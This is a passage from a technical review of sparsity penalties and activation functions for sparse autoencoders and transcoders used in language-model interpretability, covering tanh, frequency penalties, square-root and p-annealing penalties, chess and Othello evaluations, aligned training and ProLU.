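Two months later, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used tanh with JumpReLU to train cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. The team trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the combination modestly outperformed alternatives on squared error and L0, but suspected that other penalties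 and activation functions could do about as well. This endorsement is much weaker than the "wide margin" over L1 in 2024, probably because the alternatives had improved.

High-frequency features appeared in these transcoders too. In April 2025, Anthropic examined the ten most frequently active features in the 30-million-feature transcoder and found plausible interpretations for six. Many concerned tokenization or grammar, such as newlines, commas, content words, and places where a sentence could end. The researchers had often assumed that features like these were noise. They were also surprised to find them in such a large transcoder, where training might have split each one into many narrower features.

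The April note does not repeat the 2024 comparison. It includes no matching L1 transcoder, so it does not establish whether tanh still produces more high-frequency features than L1. Anthropic did keep using the tanh penalty without eliminating these features. It is unclear whether Anthropic still uses tanh, because a June 2026 Anthropic note on newer autoencoders does not specify their sparsity penalty.

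### Penalizing frequency directly

Smith and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the penalty so that it would remove high-frequency features. They added a term that also depends on the spread of the frequencies. Apart from constants, a feature of frequency p costs

p + p²/p₀

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty, and p₀ sets the frequency above which the second part is larger. With p₀ = 0.1, the total penalty is 1% larger than L0 alone for a feature active on 0.1% of tokens, and six times as large as L0 alone for a feature active on half of all tokens.

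A penalty on p² alone would be simpler, but it penalizes rare features too little. For a fixed mean, minimizing it also minimizes the variance of the frequencies, which removes both very rare and very frequent features and bunches the rest around the mean. Keeping the linear part of the penalty leaves the low end of the distribution almost unchanged.

The team tested the new penalty on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder. It suppressed high-frequency features with no noticeable effect on the rest of the distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for a standard JumpReLU autoencoder at the same L0, but compared well with gated and TopK autoencoders.

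The effect on interpretability was less clear. The team had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new text. The plain averages of the prediction scores showed no clear pattern. When weighted by frequency, the scores tended to be higher with the new penalty than with standard JumpReLU, although gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. For nearly all the other autoencoders, the weighted scores fell as L0 rose. Under the new penalty they began to rise again at high L0, and the team had no good explanation for this.

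Smith and colleagues doubted that the penalty was an improvement, partly because it might split a frequent feature into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. The formula strongly favors such a split. With p₀ = 0.1, one feature active on half of all tokens has a penalty of 3.0, while five features that divide the same tokens among them, each active on 10%, have a total penalty of 1.0. L0 stays the same and the frequency plot looks better, but the model is no easier to understand.

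A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the work that describes the penalty, raised a similar objection. Frequent features might be directions in a part of the activation space that the model uses on most tokens. Breaking them up could then raise interpretability scores while moving the autoencoder further from the model's own features. One of the researchers agreed that this was plausible. Another argued that an ad hoc training method is acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter replied that automated interpretability scores do not reliably measure that.

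Google DeepMind adopted the idea in a modified form anyway. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public release of autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. Their main penalty holds L0 near a chosen target, and a secondary one penalizes high-frequency features. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the secondary penalty prevented these features from forming.

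### Are high-frequency features real?

Whether that is a benefit depends on what the removed features represented. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether high-frequency features come from the language model or from the way researchers train autoencoders. Working at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they

1. trained a TopK autoencoder and found the subspace spanned by its high-frequency features,
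2. removed that subspace from the model's activations, and
3. trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

The new autoencoder had far fewer high-frequency features. When the researchers instead removed the subspace of the same number of ordinary features, the high-frequency features reappeared. Longer training did not reduce their number either.

This is good evidence that the features reflect something in the activations. The training method also matters, because Anthropic's L1 and tanh autoencoders differed in how many high-frequency features they learned. A plausible explanation for both results is that the model uses some directions on most tokens, and the penalty affects whether an autoencoder represents them with a few frequent features or many rarer ones.

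The directions of the high-frequency features partly explain why they are active so often. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature activations cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the two is active on almost every token. Anthropic found no such pairs in its transcoder, but there is no particular reason to expect them there, because a transcoder represents computations.

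Sun and colleagues also identified what some of the features do. In early layers, several track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a group. At layer 25, about a fifth of the high-frequency features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another group affects how uncertain the model's predictions are. Removing one such direction changed the uncertainty much more than removing random directions. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the model's normalization step, through which they believed the direction acted. Because this evidence comes from intervening in the model, it is stronger than a plausible label.

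The early-layer features resemble several on Farrell's list, which also came from an early layer and included features for sentence position and nouns. This resemblance makes it less likely that Farrell's frequent features were mostly meaningless. It offers little evidence about the frequent features in Anthropic's 2024 experiment, which the team found hard to interpret and did not describe individually.

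Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the high-frequency features they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Even the real ones may be hard to interpret individually. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned the same high-frequency subspace but divided it into different features. When several directions are active on most tokens, many combinations of them reconstruct the activations equally well, and a sparsity penalty does little to favor the one the model uses. Sun and colleagues therefore argue against penalizing these features away and suggest autoencoders that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces.

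## Square-root and annealed power penalties

The tanh penalty levels off, so all strong activations receive about the same penalty. A penalty that raises each activation to a power below 1 keeps rising, but more and more slowly. It is also simpler, with one exponent and one coefficient. Researchers have tried it with a fixed square root and with an exponent that falls during training.

### The square root on Pythia-70M

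*Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) penalizes the sum of the square roots of the activations instead of the sum of the activations. Lucia Quirke had already trained a few autoencoders this way and had the impression that they produced fewer weak, uninterpretable activations.

Riggs and Brinkmann trained the autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 400 million tokens. They did not use resampling, which reinitializes dead features during training, or ghost gradients, which give inactive features an artificial gradient. The setup therefore had no way to revive a feature once the penalty had made it inactive on every input.

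At most sparsity levels, the square-root penalty gave lower squared error and lower cross-entropy loss than L1 at the same L0. The advantage disappeared at the sparse end, and at an L0 of about 15 the square-root penalty was worse.

The largest improvement was in the L2 ratio. This is what the slope rule predicts, since strong activations supply most of a reconstruction's length and the square root shrinks them least. The cosine similarity between reconstruction and input also improved, which matters more for the error. For an input of length 1, a reconstruction with length ρ and cosine similarity c has a squared error of

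1 + ρ² − 2ρc

With c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.20. Lengthening the reconstruction to the best value, ρ = 0.9, lowers the error only to 0.19, while raising c to 0.92 and keeping ρ at 0.8 lowers it to 0.17.

Less shrinkage can also improve the reconstruction's direction, because L1 shrinks weak features by a larger proportion than strong ones. Suppose two features at right angles have strengths of 4 and 1. With the coefficients used earlier, L1 reduces them to 3.5 and 0.5, which turns the reconstruction about 6 degrees toward the stronger feature. The square-root penalty reduces them to 3.95 and 0.90, which turns it about 1 degree. The autoencoder may also have learned better decoder directions, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

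### Rare features and the fourth root

The square-root autoencoders had more very rare features, which Riggs and Brinkmann considered a drawback because Anthropic had found such features mostly uninterpretable. They counted a feature as very rare if its frequency was below 1 in 100,000. They measured frequencies on 100,000 tokens, so a feature below this cutoff never fired in the sample and could have been extremely rare or dead.

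Dead features would be unsurprising because the square-root penalty pushes so hard on activations near zero. They might also explain the poor result at an L0 of 15, since reaching that sparsity requires a larger penalty coefficient, which could kill more features. Riggs and Brinkmann didn't test this.

They also tried taking the square root twice, which gives a fourth root, and it did worse than a single square root. The one-feature formulas predict the opposite. Repeating the earlier break-even calculation for any power p below 1 shows that, at the threshold, the best output jumps from zero to a fraction

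2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

of the true strength. That is two thirds for the square root and six sevenths for the fourth root. With both thresholds at 0.5, the fourth root shrinks every active feature less:

| True strength | Square root | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.99 |

One possible reason for the poor result is that a ReLU encoder's output can't jump from zero to a positive value at a threshold. A straight line through the fourth root's ideal outputs at strengths 1 and 4 reaches zero at a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the square root. An encoder that gets the strong activations right would therefore let in nearly all the interference that the threshold should exclude. The other likely reason is that a lower power makes training more prone to poor local optima.

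### Why the scale of the activations matters

Riggs and Brinkmann point out that √a is larger than a below 1 and smaller than a above 1, and that this crossover point is arbitrary. The activations in their autoencoders happened to be small. In a few examples they examined, the median was 0.28 under L1 and 0.43 under the square root. (Part of that rise may come from removing weak activations, which raises the median even if no activation grows.)

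Shrinkage depends more on the penalty's slope than on its value. With equal coefficients, √a and a have the same slope at an activation of 0.25. The square-root penalty pushes activations toward zero more strongly than L1 below that point and less strongly above it. If the activations in another layer were all around 10, the square-root penalty would push nearly all of them down less than L1 would, and the same coefficient would do little to make the autoencoder sparse.

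The share of an activation that each penalty removes shows how sensitive they are to scale:

- L1: λ / (2g)
- Square root: λ / (4a^1.5)

If all activations grow by the same factor, retuning λ can correct for it. Riggs and Brinkmann suggested shifting the penalty with √(0.1a), but this is about 0.32√a, so it only changes the coefficient. Shifting the penalty's steep region relative to the threshold would require a different function, such as √(a + ε) − √ε, which also has a finite slope at zero.

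Retuning can't help when the scale varies within one dataset. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports an extreme case in OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Its activation vectors have a length of about 300 at the first move and about 23 at every other. If feature activations at the first move are larger by the same factor, the share of each activation that L1 removes is 13 times smaller there than at other moves. With the square-root penalty, the share is 47 times smaller. Scaling every input to the same length before training avoids this problem.

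### p-annealing

In July 2024, Karvonen and colleagues proposed changing the power during training. The team included Wright, who had earlier worked on refitting magnitudes, and both authors of the square-root post. Their method, p-annealing, adapts a technique from compressed sensing, a field that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. The sparsity penalty is

λ Σ fᵢ^p

The power penalty equals the L1 penalty when p = 1 and approaches a count of the active features as p approaches 0.

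1. Keep p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, a little over a quarter of the run.
2. Lower p linearly from then on, so that it reaches 0.2 at the end.
3. Whenever p changes, rescale λ so that the total penalty on recent batches stays the same.

The third step uses the formula

λ_new = λ_old × (Σ f^p_old) / (Σ f^p_new)

where both sums run over the feature activations in the most recent batches. Without this step, a coefficient that suits the end of training is far too weak at the start. An activation of 0.1, for example, adds 0.1 to the sum when p is 1 but 0.63 when p is 0.2. Karvonen and colleagues found that annealing with a constant λ worked worse than using a constant power from the beginning.

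The rescaling keeps the penalty's value constant, but its slope still changes. Suppose an input has three active features, with activations of 4, 0.5 and 0.01, and λ starts at 1. Rescaling raises λ to 1.61 at p = 0.5 and to 1.74 at p = 0.2. If the activations stayed the same, the push on each would be:

| Activation | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.61 |
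| 0.01 | 1 | 8.0 | 13.9 |

Annealing moves the pressure from strong activations to very weak ones, and it also lowers the pressure overall. If each push is multiplied by its activation, the total always equals p times the penalty. Holding the penalty constant while p falls to 0.2 therefore cuts that total to a fifth. With a squared-error loss, the feature at 4 would lose 0.5 of its strength at the start and 0.06 at the end. (The baseline loss in the paper uses the length of the error instead of its square, so the exact amounts differ there.)

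The table also suggests why starting at a low power fails. Early in training, features with poorly aligned directions activate weakly, and at an activation of 0.01 a low-power penalty pushes them toward zero many times harder than L1 does. By the time annealing begins, the useful features should have activations large enough that lowering p weakens the push on them.

The fourth root may have failed because it was used from the first step of training. Annealing ends at an exponent of 0.2, lower than the fourth root's 0.25, and still gave good results. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose.

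### Scoring features on chess and Othello

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on models of board games, where they could compute the true state of the board. They used one model trained on 20 million random Othello games and another trained on 16 million human chess games. Both models receive only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that simple classifiers can recover the state of the board from the models' activations.

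The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers. They then listed board properties such as "there is a knight on f3" and defined two measures.

**Coverage** measures whether single features match single properties. A feature counts as predicting a property when its activation exceeds a set fraction of its maximum. Each property's score is the highest F1, which combines precision and recall, that any feature achieves. Coverage is the average of these scores over all properties, at whichever fraction from 0 to 90% gives the highest average.

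**Board reconstruction** measures how well the features together represent the whole board. For each feature, the researchers use training games to find the board properties it predicts with at least 95% precision. On new games, they mark a property as present if any of its high-precision features is active, then compute F1 for the resulting board.

Coverage and board reconstruction differ most for features that represent combinations of pieces. Suppose a feature is active exactly when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3, and that this happens in a fifth of all positions with a white knight on f3. Its precision for the knight is perfect, but its recall is 20%, so its F1 is 0.33. The feature adds little to coverage, but it is useful for board reconstruction, where other features can identify the knight in the remaining positions.

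A feature's meaning can depend on how strongly it activates, even when its weak activations aren't noise. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post by Karvonen about the work, describes a chess feature that shows this. Whenever the feature was active, there was a 98% chance of a white knight on f3, and above 20% of its maximum activation the chance was 100%. It also indicated a black bishop on g4, with 79% precision at any activation and 98% above half its maximum.

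The best autoencoder scores were far above those for models with random weights but below those of linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the correct answers.

| Measure | Best autoencoder, random model | Best autoencoder, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
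| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The published Othello coverage score of 0.52 is probably too low. Cao and colleagues found that the evaluation code divides by 192 properties but scores only 128, because it excludes empty squares. No autoencoder can therefore score above 0.667. If the 0.52 was calculated this way, it is 78% of the maximum. The error lowers every autoencoder's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between training methods.

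The random-model baseline is even more important for interpreting scores on more strategic chess properties. The best feature for whether the player still has a queen scored 0.96, but an autoencoder for a random model reached 0.93, because the answer depends heavily on how far the game has gone. For pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king, the score was 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the random model.

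### Where p-annealing matched the gated design

Karvonen and colleagues compared standard and gated autoencoders, each trained with and without p-annealing. In the gated version, the annealed penalty replaces the L1 term on the part of the encoder that decides which features are active. The researchers plotted the results of many runs instead of giving one score per method.

All three alternatives were Pareto improvements over the standard autoencoder on L0 and loss recovered. The standard design also had consistently better coverage with p-annealing than with L1, comparable to that of gated autoencoders trained without annealing. The gated design recovered more of the chess model's loss in some cases, but its forward pass takes 50% more compute.

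Karvonen's blog post is more favorable to annealing. It reports that annealed autoencoders typically had the best coverage, even where their L0 and loss recovered were very close to those of gated ones. The paper describes annealing as on par with the gated design in one place and as clearly better on the new measures in another. A fair reading of both is that annealing is at least as good as the gated design on coverage.

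p-annealing also reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did. The relative reconstruction bias γ was around 0.98 in chess and 0.80 in Othello, so the chess autoencoders had little overall shrinkage to correct.

The annealed autoencoders must have improved coverage mainly because their features were active on more appropriate inputs, since better magnitudes can't explain much of the gain. Coverage compares each activation with the feature's own maximum, so doubling all of a feature's activations leaves its score unchanged, and adding a constant to the active ones has almost the same effect as choosing a slightly different threshold.

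Later, in November 2026, Cao and colleagues used the released Othello autoencoders to detect illegal moves. They measured how much the feature activations changed from one turn to the next, and treated an unusually small change as a sign that the latest move was illegal. Their score was the probability that an illegal move looks more suspicious than a legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's raw activations scored 0.68. The gated autoencoder scored about 0.75, the best of eight types, which included the standard, p-annealed and gated p-annealed versions.

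The result comes from one autoencoder of each type, at an L0 near 219, which is much denser than researchers normally choose for interpretation. It also depends on distances between whole sets of activations, while the coverage metric scores each feature separately, so an autoencoder could easily do well on one measure but not the other.

### Dead features and aligned training

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) measured how many features p-annealing leaves unused, which the board-game results don't show. The tests used layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with autoencoders of 4,096 features trained on 50 million tokens. With p-annealing alone, the share of features that ever fired leveled off at about 73%, leaving about 27% (roughly 1,100 features) dead. Standard ReLU autoencoders of the same size had about 20% dead features, so annealing may have made the problem somewhat worse, but much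 of it occurs without annealing.

Brzozowski and Chung trace dead features to a mismatch between the encoder and the decoder. Each feature has an encoder direction e, which detects it, and a decoder direction d, which adds it to the reconstruction. The feature's alignment score is the dot product e · d. In trained autoencoders, these scores cluster near 0 and near 1. Features with higher scores were more likely to appear in a second, larger autoencoder (a correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier for a language model to explain (0.32).

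The score has a simple meaning in the one-feature case. If the input is the feature's decoder direction at strength g, the encoder outputs

a = ReLU((e · d)g + b)

A score of 1 means the output rises by one unit for each unit of true strength, while a score near 0 means the encoder barely responds to the direction the decoder adds.

Aligned training fixes every score at exactly 1. It learns an unrestricted vector v for each feature and computes the encoder direction from it:

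e = v + ((1 − v · d) / ‖d‖²) d

For example, if d has length 1 and v · d is 0.2, the formula adds 0.8d. The part of v perpendicular to d stays free, so the encoder can still adjust to avoid interference from other features. An older approach, which tied the encoder direction completely to the decoder direction, also reduced dead features but gave worse reconstructions.

Fixing the score doesn't remove shrinkage, because the bias b can still lower every active output by a constant. p-annealing weakens the pressure that makes b too negative, so the two methods address different problems. When Brzozowski and Chung combined them, almost no features died at any sparsity level they tested, and the combination explained more of the variance in the activations at most levels. p-annealing alone scored slightly better on loss recovered, but only for the sparsest autoencoders.

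This comparison shows what aligned training adds to p-annealing. Showing what p-annealing adds to aligned training would also require the same plots to include aligned autoencoders trained with L1.

### Reweighted, logarithmic and ratio penalties

Chaudhry and colleagues, who give each feature its own L1 weight, built a correction for scale into the weights. With hᵢ for the running average of feature i's activation, the weight is

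wᵢ = (h_ref / hᵢ)^γ

where h_ref is the mean of hᵢ over the most active features, and γ here is an exponent unrelated to the reconstruction bias. The method also keeps the weights within fixed limits. Doubling every activation doubles both averages and leaves the weights unchanged, although the overall coefficient still depends on scale.

The exponent γ plays a role similar to p. The slope of a^p is proportional to a^(p − 1), so γ = 0.5 gives weights with the same shape as the square root's slope. The weights depend on a feature's average instead of its current activation. With γ = 0.5, a feature whose average is a hundredth of h_ref gets a weight of 10. With γ = 1, which corresponds to a logarithmic penalty, it would get a weight of 100.

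Chaudhry and colleagues tested the full method, including its small penalty on squared activations, on artificial data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. No features died when the feature directions were unrelated, though reconstruction was slightly worse. When every pair of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, about 41% of the features died, compared with over 95% in a TopK autoencoder. However, they trained every autoencoder without the auxiliary losses normally used with TopK to prevent dead features, so the comparison exaggerates the method's advantage over TopK as used in practice.

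A logarithmic penalty on each activation can also help separate active units from inactive ones. Lu and colleagues trained autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the logarithmic penalty split the hidden activations into large activations and very small ones, while L1 left no clear boundary. This separation matters less for a ReLU autoencoder, which can already output exact zeros.

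In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and colleagues (2026) penalize the sum of the activations divided by the L2 norm of the activation vector. This ratio is 4 for 16 equal activations and 1 for a single activation. Shrinking all activations by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, so the penalty doesn't reward uniform shrinkage. But it rewards lowering weak activations and raising strong ones, which could make strong features appear too strong. Jacquier and colleagues used the penalty in TopK autoencoders for vision models, where it concentrated information in fewer features and made reconstructions less sensitive to changing k after training.

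## ProLU: a threshold that leaves the magnitude alone

Concave penalties change the loss but keep the ReLU encoder, whose negative biases exclude interference from other features but also lower genuine activations. Taggart (2024) proposed ProLU (short for Proportional ReLU), an activation function that uses the bias only as a threshold.

### One bias, two strengths

Suppose interference can raise a feature's encoder output to nearly 1 when the feature is absent, so the encoder needs a bias of −1 to keep the feature off. When the feature is present, its true strength is 2 half the time and 10 the other half. If the encoder measures both strengths correctly before adding the bias, the ReLU outputs 1 and 9, so the weak activation loses half its strength and the strong one loses a tenth.

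Training can partly make up for this by scaling up the encoder weights. With a scale of r, the output for a true strength g is rg − 1:

| Encoder scale r | Output at strength 2 | Output at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 1.115 | 1.23 | 10.15 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 14 |

The output is exactly right only when rg − 1 = g, so each r gives the correct output for only one strength, 1/(r − 1). The third row minimizes squared error over the two strengths. Its output is nearly right for the strong activation but 38% too low for the weak one, because errors on strong activations dominate the fit. A larger r also amplifies interference. At r = 1.5, any interference above 0.67 is enough to overcome the bias.

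The offset from the bias and the shrinkage from the L1 penalty have different causes, although they look the same. In the one-feature derivation, a ReLU encoder produces the L1 shrinkage by setting its bias to −λ/2. In the table λ is zero, and the encoder still needs the bias to keep out interference. Autoencoders trained without an L1 penalty do learn such biases. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) found large negative biases in one autoencoder trained to reconstruct corrupted images and in another penalized for hidden units that react too sharply to small changes in the input.

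### The ProLU function

Write m for a feature's encoder output before the bias, so that m is one entry of E(x − b₀). ProLU is

ProLU(m, b) = m if m > 0 and m + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

With b = −1, the feature is active when m exceeds 1, and its activation then equals m. The two strengths in the example give activations of 2 and 10.

| m | ReLU(m + b) | ProLU(m, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
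| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |

ProLU restores a property that Taggart calls scale consistency. Taggart breaks it into three requirements. If two inputs each activate a feature, their sum should produce the sum of their activations. Multiplying an input that activates the feature by a number above 1 should multiply the activation by the same number. A negative bias should still produce a threshold below which the feature is off. A ReLU with a bias of −1 meets only the third requirement. Inputs of strength 2 and 10 give activations of 1 and 9, which add up to 10, but the combined input of 12 gives 11.

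A baseline autoencoder already learns a threshold for each feature through its encoder bias. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the ReLU's threshold as fixed at zero and ProLU's as learnable, which is true if the ReLU function is considered by itself, without the bias.

A positive bias has no effect under ProLU, since m must be above zero anyway. In a comment on the post, Taggart said it would be a bad sign if most biases were positive, but he guessed from memory of the training histograms that 80–99% were negative. He had also tried a hybrid with an ordinary ReLU for features with positive biases, and it made no notable difference.

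ProLU's forward computation matches the cut-offs that researchers apply after training, but ProLU applies its cut-off during training, so the encoder and decoder directions can adapt to it.

### TRec, ten years earlier

Krueger commented on the post that he, Konda and colleagues had introduced the function in a paper a decade earlier. They called it TRec, for truncated rectified, and they too had traced the problem to using a hidden unit both to select a direction and to set its coefficient.

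Konda and colleagues considered which inputs an autoencoder can reproduce exactly. Without a bias, a unit that uses the same direction to encode and decode can reproduce every positive multiple of that direction, but with a negative bias it can reproduce at most one point on the line, for the same reason that each row of the first table suits only one strength. An autoencoder with large negative biases therefore behaves somewhat like a clustering algorithm, which stores typical points and pulls inputs toward them. They expected this to matter most for data that varies in many independent ways at once.

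Their results roughly fit that expectation. On Hollywood2, a set of film clips showing 12 kinds of human action, features from a TRec autoencoder reached an average precision of 50.4, compared with 45.2 for an autoencoder with the penalty on sharp reactions. On small color photographs, the best accuracies were almost equal, at 64.1% and 63.9%. These scores measure classification, so they are weak evidence of whether the features are interpretable.

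Konda and colleagues gave all TRec units the same fixed threshold, usually 1.0, and trained on squared error alone. They removed the threshold after training because they wanted sparsity only as an aid to learning, whereas researchers who want to interpret features need the sparsity to remain.

Taggart had not known of the paper and added it to the post. In reply to Krueger, he described his own contribution as giving each feature its own threshold and defining substitute gradients so that the threshold could be learned during training. He also added an L1 penalty, which TRec did not have.

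### Why the bias gets no gradient

Suppose m is 2 and b is −1, so the activation is 2. Changing b to −1.1 leaves the activation at 2. ProLU's slope with respect to b is therefore zero, except at the jump, where it is undefined, so ordinary gradient descent would never change the biases. TRec avoids this problem by keeping its threshold fixed during training.

The loss averaged over many inputs does change smoothly with the threshold. Raising a threshold from 1 to 1.1 switches off the activations between those values, which lowers L0 and usually adds some error. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) derives the slope of this average and estimates it from activations close to the threshold. Taggart's post, published three months earlier, takes a cruder approach and offers a choice of two substitutes for the missing gradient. Both leave ProLU's output unchanged and differ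 only in the slopes used in training.

**The ReLU-like substitute** copies the gradient of a ReLU encoder. A ReLU encoder depends on m and b only through their sum, so its slope with respect to each is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't. The slope of 1 with respect to m is also correct for ProLU, and Taggart uses the same value for b.

**The straight-through substitute** starts by writing ProLU as a product,

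ProLU(m, b) = ReLU(m) · T(m + b)

where T(u) is 1 for u above zero and 0 otherwise. The product rule gives

slope in m = T(m) · T(m + b) + ReLU(m) · T′(m + b)

slope in b = ReLU(m) · T′(m + b)

The true T′ is zero everywhere except at the jump. As the straight-through estimator that replaces it, Taggart chose T itself, which is also the slope of a ReLU. Researchers had already used this choice to train networks with rounded, low-precision values. When the feature is active, every T equals 1, so the slopes are

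1 + m for the encoder output, and m for the bias

When the feature is inactive both are zero. The code in nqgl (2024), *ProLU PyTorch Implementation*, computes the two versions this way. With b = −1, they give:

| m | True slopes (m, b) | ReLU-like (m, b) | Straight-through (m, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 11, 10 |

The last row shows how far the straight-through version departs from the real effect of the bias. A small change to a threshold of 1 can't switch off an activation of 10, yet that input influences the bias five times as much as an activation of 2 does, other things being equal. The top row shows that a feature that stays below its threshold on every input gets no gradient in either version, a weakness they share with the ReLU.

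The size of the straight-through slopes is also arbitrary. Taggart pointed out that T² equals T, since T is always 0 or 1. Differentiating T² instead of T gives 2T · T′, which is twice as large for an active feature. One could therefore multiply the substitute for T′ by any positive constant k, which gives slopes of 1 + km and km. Rescaling the data has a similar effect. If all activations grew tenfold, an encoder output of 2 would become 20 and its slope would rise from 3 to 21, while the ReLU-like slope would stay at 1.

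A commenter who had worked on something similar at OpenAI asked why the straight-through version changes the gradient for m, when only b lacks a real gradient. Taggart replied that he thought he had tried the substitute gradient on the bias alone and found it "significantly worse". He was fairly sure the reverse had not worked well either, but he could not explain why. He had found the gradients by experiment and only later noticed that they follow from a straight-through estimator.

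### What L1 does to a ProLU feature

The main theoretical objection to ProLU as a fix for shrinkage is that Taggart still trained it with an L1 penalty on the activation magnitudes. For a feature of fixed strength g, the best activation is therefore still g − λ/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that detects features.

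ProLU does change the pattern of the shrinkage when a feature's strength varies. For an isolated feature above its threshold, the output is rg, a straight line through zero. The penalty can't subtract a constant from it and can only lower r. Minimizing the average loss over the inputs where the feature is active gives

r = 1 − λ · mean(g) / (2 · mean(g²))

For strengths of 2 and 10 in equal numbers, with λ = 1 and no interference, r is 1 − 6/104, or about 0.942.

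| | ReLU | ProLU |
|---|---|---|
| Output at strength 2 | 1.5 | 1.88 |
| Output at strength 10 | 9.5 | 9.42 |
| Ratio of the two | 6.3 | 5 |
| Average shortfall | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Average squared error | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Every activation now shrinks by the same percentage, about 6%, so the ratios between weak and strong activations stay the same. The benefit depends on how much activation strength varies, and there is none if the strength is constant.

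Wright and Sharkey's refit also works better when shrinkage is proportional. In this example, a single multiplier of 1.06 would restore both ProLU outputs exactly. Another option is to replace L1 with a concave penalty. Taggart tested ProLU's competitors and related methods with the square-root penalty as well as L1.

These figures assume the correct slope for the encoder weights, which the ReLU-like version uses. The straight-through slope of 1 + m gives more weight to inputs where the feature is strong, and strong activations need a smaller percentage correction. In the example, this slope reduces the loss from about 5.8% to 5.2%.

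### Substitute gradients and rising thresholds

The same example shows what the substitutes do to the threshold. Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to the activation,

δ = 2(a − g) + λ

A positive δ means that a lower activation would reduce the loss. If interference of 1.2 passes the threshold while the feature is absent, δ is 3.4 for λ = 1. The substitute gradient then correctly lowers the bias, which raises the threshold.

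But genuine activations also affect the threshold. With r = 0.942, δ is about 0.77 at a strength of 2 and −0.15 at a strength of 10. The gradient for r weights each value by the true strength, so the two cancel. The ReLU-like gradient for the bias weights them equally, and they sum to 0.62, so the bias keeps falling and the threshold keeps rising even though there is no interference to exclude. If nothing opposes this, the threshold eventually passes 1.88 and switches off the weak activation, which raises the loss on those inputs from about 1.9 to 4.

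Whatever the particular numbers, both substitutes push the threshold up for an isolated feature whose encoder weights have settled and whose strength varies. In a real autoencoder, other effects work against this. For example, if a reconstruction falls short because another feature is missing, δ becomes more negative for the features that overlap with the missing part, and their thresholds fall. Even so, the example suggests that ProLU's training gradients push toward a lower L0 than the loss itself would.

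### The GPT-2 experiment

Taggart trained autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, each with 16 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. Training used about 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset, over roughly 100,000 steps. Across runs, Taggart varied the activation function, the penalty (L1 or square-root), and the penalty coefficient.

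The 108 runs were split into three sweeps of 30, 48 and 30. Every run reinitialized dead features, those active on fewer than about three tokens in a million, at 25,000 and 50,000 steps. Reinitialization matters for ProLU because some features get no gradient. The reinitialized encoder directions had 2% of the average length in the first two sweeps and 20% in the third. The third sweep also used a different range of coefficients for each design, because the same coefficients had given the designs L0 values that barely overlapped.

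Taggart measured how much the reconstructions worsened the language model's predictions at each L0 and reported a Pareto improvement over ReLU autoencoders with either penalty. The best combination depended on the sparsity:

- **Below an L0 of 25**, ProLU with the L1 penalty was best. Taggart's comments on the post suggest that this was the straight-through version.
- **Above an L0 of 25**, the best combination used the square-root penalty. No run with the combination that had won below 25 landed in this range.

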